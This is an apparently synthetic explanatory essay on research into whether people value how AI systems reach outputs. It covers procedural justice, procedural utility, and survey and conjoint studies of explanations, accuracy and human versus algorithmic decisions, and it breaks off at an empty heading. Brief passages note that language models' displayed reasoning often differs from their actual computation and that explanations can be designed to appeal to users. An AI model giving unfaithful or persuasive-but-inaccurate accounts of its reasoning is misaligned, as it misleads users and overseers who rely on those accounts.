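# Do people care how an AI system reaches its outputs? Methods, findings and uses

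## What it means to care about process, and why it is hard to measure

People judge a decision by its outcome and by how it was made. A litigant cares about the verdict and about having had a chance to speak, and a worker cares about the size of a pay cut and whether the manager explained it. Social psychologists began studying this concern with procedure in the 1970s, at first in mock trials, and economists later tried to include it in their theory of well-being. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now screen job applicants, advise doctors and write reports. Two systems can do equally good work in very different ways, which raises the question of whether people care how an AI system reaches its outputs.

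Suppose two systems decide on loan applications and each is right 90% of the time, but only one shows its reasons. A person who prefers that system may value reasons for their own sake. But they may also expect to spot some of the wrong decisions by reading the reasons, or doubt that a system nobody can look into really is right 90% of the time. Someone who values reasons for their own sake would still want them however accurate the systems became. The hope of catching errors would fade as errors became rarer, and the doubt would fade as the system built up a good record. The preference alone is therefore weak evidence that people care about process itself, and much of the research on the subject tries to find out why they have it.

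### Output, outcome and process

An output is what a system delivers, such as an answer, a decision, a text or a finished task. The outcome is how the output affects the people concerned, including how often the system is right. The process is how the output is produced, including who or what decides, which inputs and reasons the decision is based on, what steps are followed, and what explanation and recourse people get.

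The definition of process has to be broad, because researchers use the word for at least four things. Some mean who decides, which could be the AI system alone or a person who has seen its suggestion. Others mean the reasons for the decision, such as whether a lender's system uses repayment history or postcode. A third meaning is the explanation people receive. This differs from the reasons, since a system can decide on good grounds and explain nothing, or give a fluent explanation that has little to do with its computation. An explanation is faithful when it describes the process that produced the output. The fourth meaning is recourse, a step someone can take against a decision, such as appealing to a human.

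Wanting an accurate explanation of an AI system's reasoning is different from caring what that reasoning is. In *Position*, a paper in favour of AI that reasons as its users do, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) described three equally accurate systems to survey participants. One could not accurately explain how it reached its output. Another could, but its reasoning might feel foreign to a human being. The third also explained itself accurately, and its reasoning mirrored that of a thoughtful, informed person. Anyone who prefers the third system to the second must want more than an accurate explanation, since both provide one, and so must care about the reasons, or at least about being able to follow them.

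### The value of a system

A simple formula shows where the difficulty of measurement lies. For one person and one system,

*V* = E( *u*(*O*) | *b* ) + *w*(*P*)

Here *O* is the outcome, *u*(*O*) is how good that outcome is for the person, *P* is the process, and *w*(*P*) is what the process is worth in itself. Because the person does not know the outcome in advance, the formula uses the expected value E given *b*, everything the person believes about the system. A process has instrumental value when it leads to better outcomes, and this value is included in the expected-value term. Its non-instrumental value, *w*(*P*), is what it would still be worth if it made no difference to outcomes.

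*w*(*P*) is hard to measure because process affects both terms. In the loan example, scoring a right decision 1 and a wrong one 0 gives both systems an initial expected value of 0.90. Suppose a loan officer expects to catch four in ten of the errors made by the system that shows its reasons, which raises its expected value to 0.94. Suppose the officer also lowers the opaque system's expected value to 0.85 because nobody can inspect it. (These figures are invented.) The officer now prefers the system with reasons by 0.09, even though *w*(*P*) is zero for both. A survey that recorded only the choice would find a preference for transparency, but that preference would be entirely instrumental.

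It also matters that *b* is a belief, which may be wrong. Researchers can measure how much an explanation actually improves decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's behavioural value as the average difference in accuracy between people who have it and people who do not, and applies the measure to earlier experiments. When people tried to detect deceptive texts with an AI's help, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions, though the value of explanations differed considerably between that task and sentiment classification. But people choose between systems based on what they expect, and merely seeing reasoning can raise their expectations. In the experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information that they had. They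 agreed with it in 77.3% of final decisions when they saw no reasoning and in 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that users' trust was more closely tied to their agreement with a model's verdict than to the soundness of its reasoning. A system that displays reasoning may therefore gain in the first term of the formula simply by looking more reliable.

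*w*(*P*) also need not be positive. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) disputes the assumption that explanations are valuable in themselves. It proposes that people weigh how useful an explanation is, how it makes them feel and what it adds to their understanding, and that they may avoid one that would reveal a distressing risk.

### Evidence, control and respect

The simplest reason to care about a system's process is that it helps predict the system's errors. An average accuracy of 90% does not show which cases make up the other 10%. A doctor who sees that a system relies heavily on a patient's age can guess where it will go wrong, and Keswani and colleagues cite several studies in which users in high-stakes fields want the rationale for this purpose. This reason is purely instrumental. If two systems had the same outcomes in every case a person might meet, and the person believed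 this, they would have no reason of this kind to care how the processes differed.

Research on control begins with *Procedural Justice* (1975), a book by the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They compared laboratory versions of two kinds of trial. In an "adversary" trial, each side has a lawyer who presents its case, while in an "inquisitorial" trial, the court itself gathers the facts. In one experiment, described in Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* (1977), participants were accused of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and left the rest uncertain. They then tried each participant under one of the two procedures and returned a verdict. Both the participants and people who only watched favoured the adversary trial. Verdict and procedure varied separately, so this was an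 early attempt to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the result. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred the adversary way of presenting evidence, though two of those countries do not use it.

Thibaut and Walker concluded that procedural justice depends on how control is divided between the disputants and the decision-maker. Tom Tyler's *What is procedural justice* describes their two kinds of control: process control, over the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control, over the final decision. Disputants with opposed interests were fairly willing to let a third party decide, and they liked a trial in which they kept control over presenting their case. On this account, people want process control largely because it helps them get a fair result, so its value is again instrumental.

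Diamond and Zeisel had serious reservations. The subjects were students, who may be less willing than other citizens to give power to a third party. Real European courts are also far more adversarial than the laboratory version, in which a judge might get information only by questioning the parties, so the adversary mode was compared with something close to a caricature. This damages the book's case for Anglo-American law more than it damages the finding that matters here, that people can rate two procedures differently when the verdict is the same.

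The last reason people care about process is respect. In *Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, Lind and Tyler (1988) proposed a theory that explains this concern without reference to results. As Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) restate it, people look to procedures for information about their social identity, and a procedure seems fair to them when it signals that they are full members of the group that imposes it. On this view, people value a hearing because it is given only to those who matter to the group. With an AI system, the signal would presumably come from the bank or employer that chose to use it. If so, respect should matter a good deal to a rejected borrower and hardly at all to someone reading a weather forecast.

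### Speaking too late to matter

The two theories differ on whether people value a chance to speak when they can no longer change the result. If people want a say only to influence the result, a say that comes too late is worthless to them. If being heard signals their standing, they should still value it.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), with 179 undergraduates. An experimenter set the students a goal for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The researchers also varied whether the students received relevant information, irrelevant information or none. Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke afterwards gave lower ratings, but still higher than those who never spoke. Relevant information also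 raised the ratings. A feeling of control explained part, but not all, of the benefit of speaking.

The gap between speaking late and not speaking is a rough estimate of *w*(*P*) in the formula, since the goal no longer depended on what the student said. The gap between speaking early and speaking late is closer to the instrumental value of having a say. Both gaps appeared, so neither theory explains the whole result. The experiment is limited because the stakes were small, the subjects were students, and a fairness rating does not measure how much someone would give up to be heard. A student might also have hoped that a late opinion would count next time.

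Studies outside the laboratory can involve larger stakes, but they provide weaker evidence about cause. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) emphasizes a study by Lind and colleagues of litigants in court-ordered arbitration, in disputes over as much as $800,000. Litigants who thought the arbitration was fair were much more likely to accept the award, and perceived fairness predicted acceptance better than the size of the award did. But nobody randomly assigned litigants to fair and unfair hearings, and people who were content with an award for some other reason may have judged the hearing more favorably afterward.

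### Procedural utility

Frey and colleagues wanted economists to take such findings seriously. They define procedural utility as the well-being people gain from living and acting under institutionalised processes, insofar as these support a positive sense of self. They argue that it meets three psychological needs: autonomy, relatedness (being a respected member of a group) and competence. Lind and Tyler's concept of standing falls under relatedness. Much of what Thibaut and Walker call control falls under autonomy and competence, so people value control for its own sake as well as for the results it helps them get.

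Frey and colleagues argue that it is useful to have a separate name for the enjoyment people get from a fair procedure. An economist may object that this enjoyment is just another outcome. They accept that "outcome" can be defined that broadly, but reply that economists in practice use it to mean instrumental outcomes, often sums of money. They compare the separate name to "transaction costs", a term that proved useful even though it described things that were always costs. Similarly, the satisfaction of having an AI system's explanation can be called an outcome, but then nobody can ask whether an accurate system without explanations is missing anything.

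Frey and Stutzer's best evidence compares citizens with foreigners in Swiss cantons, which differ in how far citizens can launch and vote on referendums. Foreigners in the same canton live with the results of those votes but cannot take part. Using more than 6,000 interviews, Frey and Stutzer found that wider participation rights went with higher life satisfaction in both groups, and that the effect was about three times larger for citizens. The effect among foreigners thus serves as a measure of what the better policies are worth. The additional effect among citizens may be procedural utility, but it may also arise because citizens and foreigners benefit differently from the same policies.

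Frey and colleagues add procedural utility to the other arguments of the utility function, much as the formula above does, but warn that the two parts are not fully separable. Litigants mind an unfair procedure most when they lose, but a fair procedure can also make a loss harder to bear, since the loser can no longer blame the authority. If *w* depends on *O* in this way, a study in which everyone gets good news may find a different value for the same process than a study of people who have just been rejected.

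Process can also have value for a community, apart from any individual's sense of self. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that letting an AI choose research priorities would bypass the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about, even if the AI chose correctly. This is an argument, not a finding about what people want, but it describes a value that greater accuracy could not replace.

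When two systems produce equal outcomes, respect and deliberation are still reasons to care about process, but evidence about errors is not. Control no longer matters as a way to correct mistakes, though it keeps whatever value people place on having a say. This holds only if final outcomes are equal after every correction and people believe they are. For example, two hiring systems might each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, but only one allows an appeal. Their stated accuracy is equal, yet an appeal could still reverse a wrong rejection.

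### Whose preference?

Four groups of people have a stake in an AI system's process, and they want different things from it. Users work with the output and need to know when to rely on it. Decision subjects, such as job applicants, are the people the system makes decisions about. Overseers, such as loan officers, auditors and regulators, supervise, evaluate or answer for the system. Observers only look on, and most people who answer surveys about AI in courts or hospitals are in this group. *The future of artificial intelligence at work* (Langer and Landers, 2021) draws part of this distinction for the workplace, calling the targets of automated decisions "second parties" and those who watch "third parties".

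Older experiments suggest that one group's answers are a poor guide to another's. Thibaut and Walker separated three features of the adversary system, which were having two lawyers instead of one, having a lawyer on the client's side, and letting the client choose the lawyer. Each feature raised participants' satisfaction by an equal amount, but observers cared only about having two lawyers. Managers and employees also differed when Larry Heuer and colleagues (2007) asked them about a plan to prevent hepatitis in New York restaurants. Under the plan, staff would either sign a promise to wash their hands or have someone watch them do it. Employees who found the plan respectful thought it fairer. Respect made no such difference to managers, whose judgments depended more on how the plan would affect the threat of hepatitis. But the employees were the ones who would be watched, so the study cannot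 separate the effect of having authority from the effect of not being subject to the plan.

Decision subjects also can't leave as easily as most users can. A person who dislikes a chatbot can try another, but a job applicant has to accept whatever screening the employer has bought. Frey and colleagues expect procedure to matter more where switching is difficult, and point to a survey about a shop that raised its prices when demand was high. In the original case, 82% of respondents called the increase unfair, compared with 63% when customers clearly had alternatives.

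### Three ways at the problem

Stated-preference studies infer what people value from their answers to hypothetical questions. The simplest kind stipulates that two systems are equally accurate and asks which one people would rather have, in the hope that their preference reflects the process and not the expected outcomes. This works only if people accept the stipulation and don't infer other differences in outcomes from the description. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that people who learn one attribute of a scenario update their beliefs about others. For example, respondents told that a country is a democracy change their beliefs about where it is. Specifying a background detail corrects beliefs about that detail and closely related ones, but not about the rest. Respondents told that two systems are equally accurate may therefore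 accept that the error rates are the same but still suppose that an opaque system makes worse mistakes or hides a bias.

Researchers can instead vary performance along with process. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, so researchers can compare the effect of an explanation on those choices with the effect of fewer errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, use this design to test whether people value an appeal more when wrongful rejections are more common, as they should if they want it only to reverse mistakes. The choices are still hypothetical, and *The future of artificial intelligence at work* warns that heavy reliance on such vignettes may limit how far the findings generalise.

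Matched-outcome studies hold the result or the performance fixed and vary only the process. The strictest give everyone the same verdict, text or piece of advice and change only how it was produced. This leaves participants less to guess about the result, but those who cannot check a diagnosis or a legal opinion may still take its origin as a sign of its quality. Most of these studies also measure ratings of fairness or trust, which do not show what a person would give up for the better process.

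Revealed-preference studies look at choices that have real consequences for the chooser. Frey and colleagues give the standard logic using wages. Workers who value a procedure for itself should accept lower pay at a firm that uses it, and the difference in pay measures what the procedure is worth to them. With AI, researchers can ask participants to pay for an explanation or for the right to decide for themselves. Having to pay discourages careless answers, but the amount people pay reflects both terms of the formula. Someone who pays fifty cents for an explanation may only be hoping for a better decision, so to separate the two, the experimenter also has to establish what the buyer expects the explanation to do.

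## Asking people directly when accuracy is said to be equal

Keswani and colleagues recruited 150 people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific and asked them to choose between AI systems described as equally accurate. They dropped eight who had answered unusually quickly or slowly, which left 142. In the survey, the researchers labeled the three systems mentioned earlier as Process-Hidden AI (no accurate explanation), Machine-Reasoning AI (an accurate explanation of reasoning that might feel "foreign") and Human-Reasoning AI (an accurate explanation of reasoning like that of "a thoughtful, informed person").

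The researchers first asked whether respondents could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI to the other two, if all three were right equally often on average, and 86.6% could. One scenario was enough for a yes, so someone who would want human-like reasoning only for advice after a breakup would give the same answer as someone who would want it everywhere. People who used AI more were also more likely to say yes, but they did not choose Human-Reasoning AI for more of the survey's specific tasks, so the question may partly have measured how easily people think of examples.

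### Sixteen tasks

Respondents then chose which system they would rather rely on for each of sixteen tasks, again assuming equal accuracy. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five tasks, including advice about a moral dilemma, medical allocation, eligibility for parole or bail, and military targeting. Medical allocation covered two tasks (a ventilator and a kidney), so this list seems to be complete, without loans or job applications. Respondents leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for troubleshooting software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud. They leaned towards Process-Hidden AI for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, though these were among the tasks for which they were least likely to have any preference.

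The count of five out of sixteen comes from a strict test. With 142 respondents and a correction for sixteen comparisons, roughly 62% would have to choose a system before the majority counted as significant, so Human-Reasoning AI could be the most popular choice for a task and still not be counted. Respondents' roles also varied by task. They were decision subjects when the AI judged their own loan application, employers when it screened candidates for their company, and onlookers when it chose a military target, which may explain some of the differences between tasks.

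A more serious difficulty is that "equally accurate" has no clear meaning for most of the five. People can check a weather forecast the next day, but they can't check in the same way whether the right patient got the kidney. Many people would also say that such a decision is right only if it was made for the right reasons. Respondents who think this way cannot easily imagine two systems that are equally accurate but reason differently about who should live. The preference for human-like reasoning was clearest in the cases where respondents would have had the most trouble holding accuracy fixed.

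One description also sounds more attractive than the other. It uses the favourable words "thoughtful" and "informed", while the description of Machine-Reasoning AI uses "foreign", which is almost a criticism, and includes no comparable praise, such as that the system weighed more evidence than a person could. Some respondents may therefore have been choosing thoughtfulness over strangeness. The wording also fits the paper's thesis only loosely. Keswani and colleagues argue that many people want AI that reasons as they themselves would, given enough time and information, but the system in this part of the survey reasoned like a sensible person in general.

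Respondents who could imagine preferring Human-Reasoning AI briefly described their scenarios. Many wanted to know how the system had reached its conclusion, which Machine-Reasoning AI would also have told them. Some still worried about errors, despite being told to assume equal accuracy. One wanted human-like reasoning where accuracy had to be 100%, and another wanted to be able to correct a mistaken assumption behind a diagnosis. Other answers had little to do with errors. A respondent who graded students needed to explain decisions to parents, and another had learned that corporate stakeholders distrust results from a black box. These reasons are also instrumental, but making the system more accurate would not remove them. Stipulating equal accuracy therefore rules out only one kind of instrumental value.

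### Kidneys and self-driving cars

Keswani and colleagues looked more closely at two life-and-death cases. Respondents imagined buying a self-driving car that might have to choose whom to protect in an unavoidable accident, and then imagined being a hospital administrator who used AI to allocate kidneys during a staff shortage. For each case, they rated how desirable six qualities were. Most considered accuracy essential. More than a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would if they had enough time and information, and another quarter considered this very desirable. Over half rated each of the other four qualities essential or very desirable: truthful explanations, easily understood explanations, the ability to adjust the AI's reasoning, and correction of the respondent's own biases.

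The rankings are more informative than the ratings, because when every item on a list is desirable, ratings do not show which ones people would keep if they had to give some up. Respondents ranked six systems that differed in how they reasoned, how easy they were to understand and whether the user could modify them. They ranked Human-Reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modifiable first, the same system without the option to modify it second, and Machine-Reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modifiable third.

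Respondents put the human-like system ahead of the machine-like one, which is the survey's best evidence that people care about the reasons themselves. Both systems were easy to understand, so a wish for a clear explanation doesn't account for the preference. A wish for control would have favoured the machine-like system, since only that one could be modified. The new description of the human-like system also fits the paper's thesis better, because this system reasoned as the respondent would want to reason.

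The researchers also defined accuracy differently here, as how well a system's decisions matched those the respondent would make with enough time and information. This avoids having to say which patient objectively deserves the kidney, but it makes equal accuracy harder to believe. If accuracy means agreement with the respondent, a system that reasons as the respondent does seems more likely to be accurate in cases its designers did not foresee.

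The respondents also thought of their own low-stakes uses, typically choosing a film or restaurant, and high-stakes uses, typically medical decisions. For each, they rated from 0 to 5 how much each quality would affect their trust. High stakes raised the rating by 0.80 points for a clear explanation and 0.65 for accuracy, but only 0.37 for deciding as the respondent would want. So although the cases in which a majority preferred human-like reasoning were grave ones, high stakes seem to increase the demand for explanations more than the demand for a system that decides as the respondent would want.

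### Rating the importance of an explanation

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked a narrower question in a series of larger studies. Respondents rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). They did not choose between systems. "Explainable" meant that a person could understand, in non-technical terms, how the AI arrived at its decision. The definition did not cover whether the AI's reasoning resembled a human's.

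In study 1A, 170 Americans each rated twenty real applications. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half the respondents read about an AI that made recommendations to a person and half about one that decided on the person's behalf, but the ratings did not differ significantly. This is a little surprising if people want explanations in order to catch errors, because an explanation can help a doctor reject a bad recommendation but comes too late once the AI has decided. However, nobody checks an AI that decides alone, which is a reason to demand more of it, and the two considerations may have cancelled out.

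Studies 1B and 1C repeated the exercise with samples representative of the United States (258 people) and the United Kingdom (246 people), using the word "understandable" instead of "explainable". The average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, respondents rated understandability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes applications than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points higher when the AI allocated something scarce. But nearly all the applications that involved scarcity were also high-stakes, so the effects of scarcity and stakes could not be separated.

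In Study 2, the researchers could separate the effects of stakes and scarcity because they varied the two independently within the same application. For flu vaccines, for example, a respondent rated all four combinations of high or low stakes with scarce or plentiful supply. Across five applications, high stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other. The sample was small because 36 of the 120 people recruited failed the comprehension checks twice.

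Either term of the formula could explain the effects of stakes and scarcity. When the flu is deadly, a mistake does more harm, so an explanation that exposes the mistake is more useful, but people may also feel that a serious decision calls for reasons whatever its result. A mistake also does more harm when there is too little vaccine, because a dose given to the wrong person is no longer available for anyone else. But even a perfect system would then have to refuse some people, and they may want to know why.

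Study 3A comes closest to separating the terms. A representative sample of 261 Americans rated the importance of an explanation for four models, with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If an explanation helps people catch four in ten errors, as in the earlier loan example, it adds 0.16 to the expected value of a 60% accurate model (0.4 × 0.40) but only 0.04 to that of a 90% accurate one (0.4 × 0.10). Someone who wanted explanations only to catch errors should therefore care much less about them at 90%. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and the average was at least 3.72 at every level.

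This suggests that most of the stated importance does not come from the hope of catching errors. The arithmetic overstates the support for this inference, though, because ratings need not be proportional to value. A person may call a smoke alarm extremely important both in a house with a high risk of fire and in one with a quarter of that risk. Respondents also set all four sliders together, after being told that equal and unequal settings were both reasonable. An explanation also has an instrumental use besides catching errors, which is to reassure people that the accuracy figure is true.

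People can call an explanation important without giving anything up for it, and they may be poor judges of whether it helps them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants used explanations of a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, to work out what goal it was pursuing. Most of the overall ratings did not correlate with how often participants identified the goal correctly. The explanation that produced the second-highest accuracy got the lowest ratings in every category. Ratings can show that people want explanations, but they are weak evidence of whether the explanations would help. They also don't show how strongly people want them. When Nussberger and colleagues later made people give up accuracy to get an explanation, respondents on average preferred accuracy.

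### What the stipulation adds

Survey answers are much harder to interpret when the question doesn't specify how well the human and the algorithm perform. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority preferred the human. Some respondents also read a brief account of the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both, but no version described the human and the algorithm as equally good.

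Describing the algorithm's data reduced the majority for humans by eleven percentage points, while describing human expertise increased it by only three. Giving both descriptions reduced it by eight points. A few sentences about data do not change who makes the decision, so at least part of the original preference must have rested on beliefs about how well algorithms work. The rest could be attachment to human judgment or further doubts about performance, and the design cannot separate the two. Among people with good experiences of algorithms, information about the algorithm was associated with a preference for algorithms over humans. The majority for humans is not stable across studies either, since *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) had found people about equally divided between humans and algorithms across a different set of choices.

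Two medical surveys did specify how accurate the AI was. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, 52.9% of US respondents chose a human doctor over an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the clinic were about one and a half times as high if their doctor told them that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics*, patients considered a disagreement between a physician and an algorithm of proven equal accuracy. If only the physician recommended a biopsy or removal of a suspicious mole, 89% would agree to the procedure, compared with 85% if only the algorithm recommended it. When the algorithm was more accurate, 91% would follow its recommendation for the procedure and 80% would follow the physician's.

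The gap of four points is small, but it may understate how much patients care who makes the diagnosis when accuracy is equal. Agreeing to the procedure is the cautious choice when cancer is possible, and more than 80% would have agreed in every version, so the question left little room for a preference about process to appear.

### Whether respondents believe it

Research on moral dilemmas suggests that respondents told to assume equal accuracy may not fully do so. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, participants considered killing one person to save five and read that the outcomes "will" happen, but most of their probability estimates were below 100%. They were also more certain that the five would survive in "impersonal" dilemmas than in "personal" ones, which typically involve harming someone by direct physical force. These beliefs correlated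 with participants' choices.

The outcome was worded with equal certainty in both kinds of dilemma, but participants expected different outcomes depending on how the victim died. In the same way, respondents may accept for the purposes of the survey that a foreign-seeming AI is as accurate as a human-like one, and still expect the foreign-seeming AI to do worse.

An AI's performance can also have little effect on people's beliefs about AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether others were lying, with help from an AI model of either high or low accuracy. Those with the less accurate model were more inclined to think that AI did worse than the average human, but the difference was a modest 0.31 standard deviations. Telling people in a questionnaire that accuracy is equal may therefore not change their beliefs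 much either.

Neither set of surveys shows whether respondents believed what they were told about accuracy. In some of their studies, Nussberger and colleagues checked that respondents understood they were to rate importance even if the AI performed accurately, but respondents could pass that check by remembering the instruction without believing it. In their questionnaire, Keswani and colleagues did not ask respondents how accurate they expected each system to be.

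Keswani and colleagues promised only that the systems were equally accurate overall, so respondents could still worry that one makes worse mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a respondent thinks both systems are wrong in 10% of bail decisions, and that an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and a grave one does 10. If all the human-like system's mistakes are ordinary, its expected harm is 0.10 per decision. If a quarter of the foreign system's mistakes are grave, its expected harm is 0.325, more than three times as much. The respondent would strongly prefer one of two equally accurate systems without valuing process for its own sake. One more question, asking how serious people expected each system's mistakes to be, would show whether they reason this way.

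### Whether performance should be enough

Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* that trust in AI should rest primarily on its objective performance rather than on how it reasons. They point out that we trust aeroplanes and mobile phones while knowing almost nothing about how they work. If developers have tested a system against its specifications and goals, people have objective reasons to trust it. The researchers consider explanations a poorer basis for trust because they can be designed to appeal to the user. Human explanations are no better, since people have little access to the workings of their own minds and tend to make up reasons afterwards. The researchers ask whether a real black box might be more trustworthy than one that makes up explanations. They also warn that demanding transparency could limit the benefits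 of AI to what people can understand.

Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that many systems do not need to reason like their users. But they reply that in some important contexts people want, or would benefit from, an AI that thinks as they do, particularly if they could then correct its biases or mistakes. They also argue that people may refuse to use a system whose reasoning is alien to them, however well it performs.

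The two sides are partly answering different questions. Korteling and colleagues make a claim about what should earn trust, which a survey of what people want cannot refute. Keswani and colleagues mainly make a claim about what people will accept, which could be true even if those people are being unreasonable. When Keswani and colleagues do appeal to a benefit, the correction of mistakes, they give process an instrumental value that Korteling and colleagues could accept without changing their view.

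The point about confabulation is strong against many existing systems, and Keswani and colleagues themselves cite evidence that the reasoning language models display often differs from the computation behind their answers. But the point does not apply to the systems in their survey, whose explanations were accurate by definition. The aeroplane comparison is weaker than it appears, because engineers understand the engines even if passengers do not, and investigators can usually find out why one failed. This gives passengers a reason to trust aeroplanes beyond their safety record, and people would not have that reason to trust a system that nobody can explain.

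## Choices that trade process against performance

Researchers can learn how strongly people want a particular process by asking them to choose between systems with different strengths. Respondents might have to accept more errors to get a better explanation, or give up a human decision-maker to get fewer errors. Many researchers use conjoint experiments to set up these choices.

### How a conjoint experiment works

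Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran a conjoint experiment with 9,030 adults in the United States. Each respondent considered either whether to hold defendants in jail before trial or whether to grant bank loans. The researchers showed each respondent ten pairs of decision-makers. Some respondents always compared two humans, some always compared two algorithms, and the rest always compared a human with an algorithm.

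Respondents saw three figures for each decision-maker. In the pretrial version, the first was the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after the decision-maker mistakenly released them. The other two were false positive rates, the percentages of low-risk white defendants and low-risk minority defendants whom the decision-maker mistakenly kept in jail. Each figure was a random whole number between 10 and 50, drawn independently of the others. The loan version worked the same way, but its figures covered defaults and wrongly refused applicants and ranged from 0 to 10. Respondents had to choose one decision-maker from each pair and rate the performance of both.

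Because the figures are random, decision-makers with a low crime rate have, on average, the same false positive rates as those with a high one. If respondents choose the low-crime decision-makers more often, it must be because of the crime rate. To measure the effects, the researchers score each profile 1 if the respondent chose it and 0 otherwise, and run a linear regression of this score on all the features. Each coefficient estimates how much the probability of choosing a profile changes when one feature changes by one unit.

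Many features have only a few levels, such as "explanation" and "no explanation". For these, the regression gives the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes level. For example, if respondents choose 55% of the systems that offer an explanation and 45% of those that don't, the AMCE of an explanation is 10 percentage points. This is an average over respondents, the system's other features, and the systems it competed with.

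### Why an AMCE is not a majority preference

An AMCE combines how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents slightly prefer a human decision-maker, which raises their chance of choosing a profile by 5 percentage points. The other 40 strongly prefer an algorithm, and a human decision-maker lowers their chance of choosing a profile by 30 points. The AMCE of a human decision-maker is then (0.6 × 5) − (0.4 × 30) = −9 points, even though most respondents prefer a human.

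An AMCE also measures a change, so it does not show how popular an option is overall. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 adults to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or healthcare. One ignored characteristics such as race and gender and was more accurate, while the other was less accurate but had a more equal impact on different groups. When the second algorithm's loss of accuracy rose from 5 points to 10, the AMCE was −0.08, yet respondents still chose that algorithm 56% of the time. Mourali and colleagues therefore also reported marginal means, which show how often people chose an option at each level of a feature.

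The AMCE for explanations also depends on the other features in the experiment. If the systems differ enormously in accuracy, people will base most of their choices on accuracy, and explanations will change few of them. The same people could therefore produce a large AMCE for explanations in one survey and a small one in another.

### Errors, fairness and human judges

For the pretrial decision, Bansak and Paulson's regression was

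P(chosen) = 1.275 − 0.011*C* − 0.006*W* − 0.008*M* − 0.002|*W* − *M*|

Here *C* is the crime rate, and *W* and *M* are the false positive rates for white and minority defendants. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between those two rates, |*W* − *M*|. All are in percentage points.

Respondents valued removing a large racial disparity about as much as a small reduction in wrongful detention for everyone. According to the coefficients, removing a 20-point gap raises the probability of a choice by 20 × 0.002 = 0.04, and cutting both false positive rates by 3 points raises it by 3 × (0.006 + 0.008) = 0.042.

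Closing a gap, however, means changing at least one of the rates. For example, a judge might wrongly jail 20% of low-risk white defendants and 40% of low-risk minority defendants. If both rates become 30%, the equation gives a gain of 0.04 for closing the gap, a gain of 0.08 for the lower minority rate and a loss of 0.06 for the higher white rate, for a net gain of 0.06. If the white rate rises to 40% instead, closing the gap still adds 0.04, but the higher white rate subtracts 0.12, for a net loss of 0.08. By these coefficients, respondents would favor equal rates of 30% but oppose equal rates of 40%.

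The only feature of process in this experiment was who made the decision, since crime, wrongful detention and the gap are all outcomes. Although the figures for humans and algorithms came from the same ranges, respondents who compared the two were more likely to choose the human, by 7.6 percentage points for pretrial release and 4.3 points for loans. Performance could outweigh this preference. In the pretrial version, a majority would choose an algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if the algorithm's crime rate were at least 8 points lower.

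The preference for human decisions came mostly from respondents who thought humans do better in the real world, so the 7.6 points may not measure only the non-instrumental value of a human decision. In the pretrial version, about 40% believed that judges are both fairer than algorithms and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the human 63% of the time. About a third believed algorithms are better on both counts, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Some respondents may therefore not have fully believed the figures they were shown. But the researchers asked about these beliefs after the choices, so some respondents may have been justifying what they had already chosen.

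Bansak and Paulson also asked respondents directly which goal mattered most. In the pretrial version, 54% named a low crime rate, 26% named equal false positive rates for the two racial groups and 20% named a low false positive rate. More people prioritized fairness than avoiding wrongful detention, but the false positive rates affected respondents' choices much more than the gap between the two groups' rates did. This ranking hardly changed among those who named fairness as their top priority.

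The researchers suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have given the answer they thought was expected. A simpler possibility is that some respondents missed the gap because the profiles showed the two rates but not the difference between them. If careless respondents had missed it, the gap should have mattered more to those who spent longer on the survey or had a degree, but it did not. Nobody tested what would happen if the profiles displayed the gap.

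### Giving up explanations for accuracy

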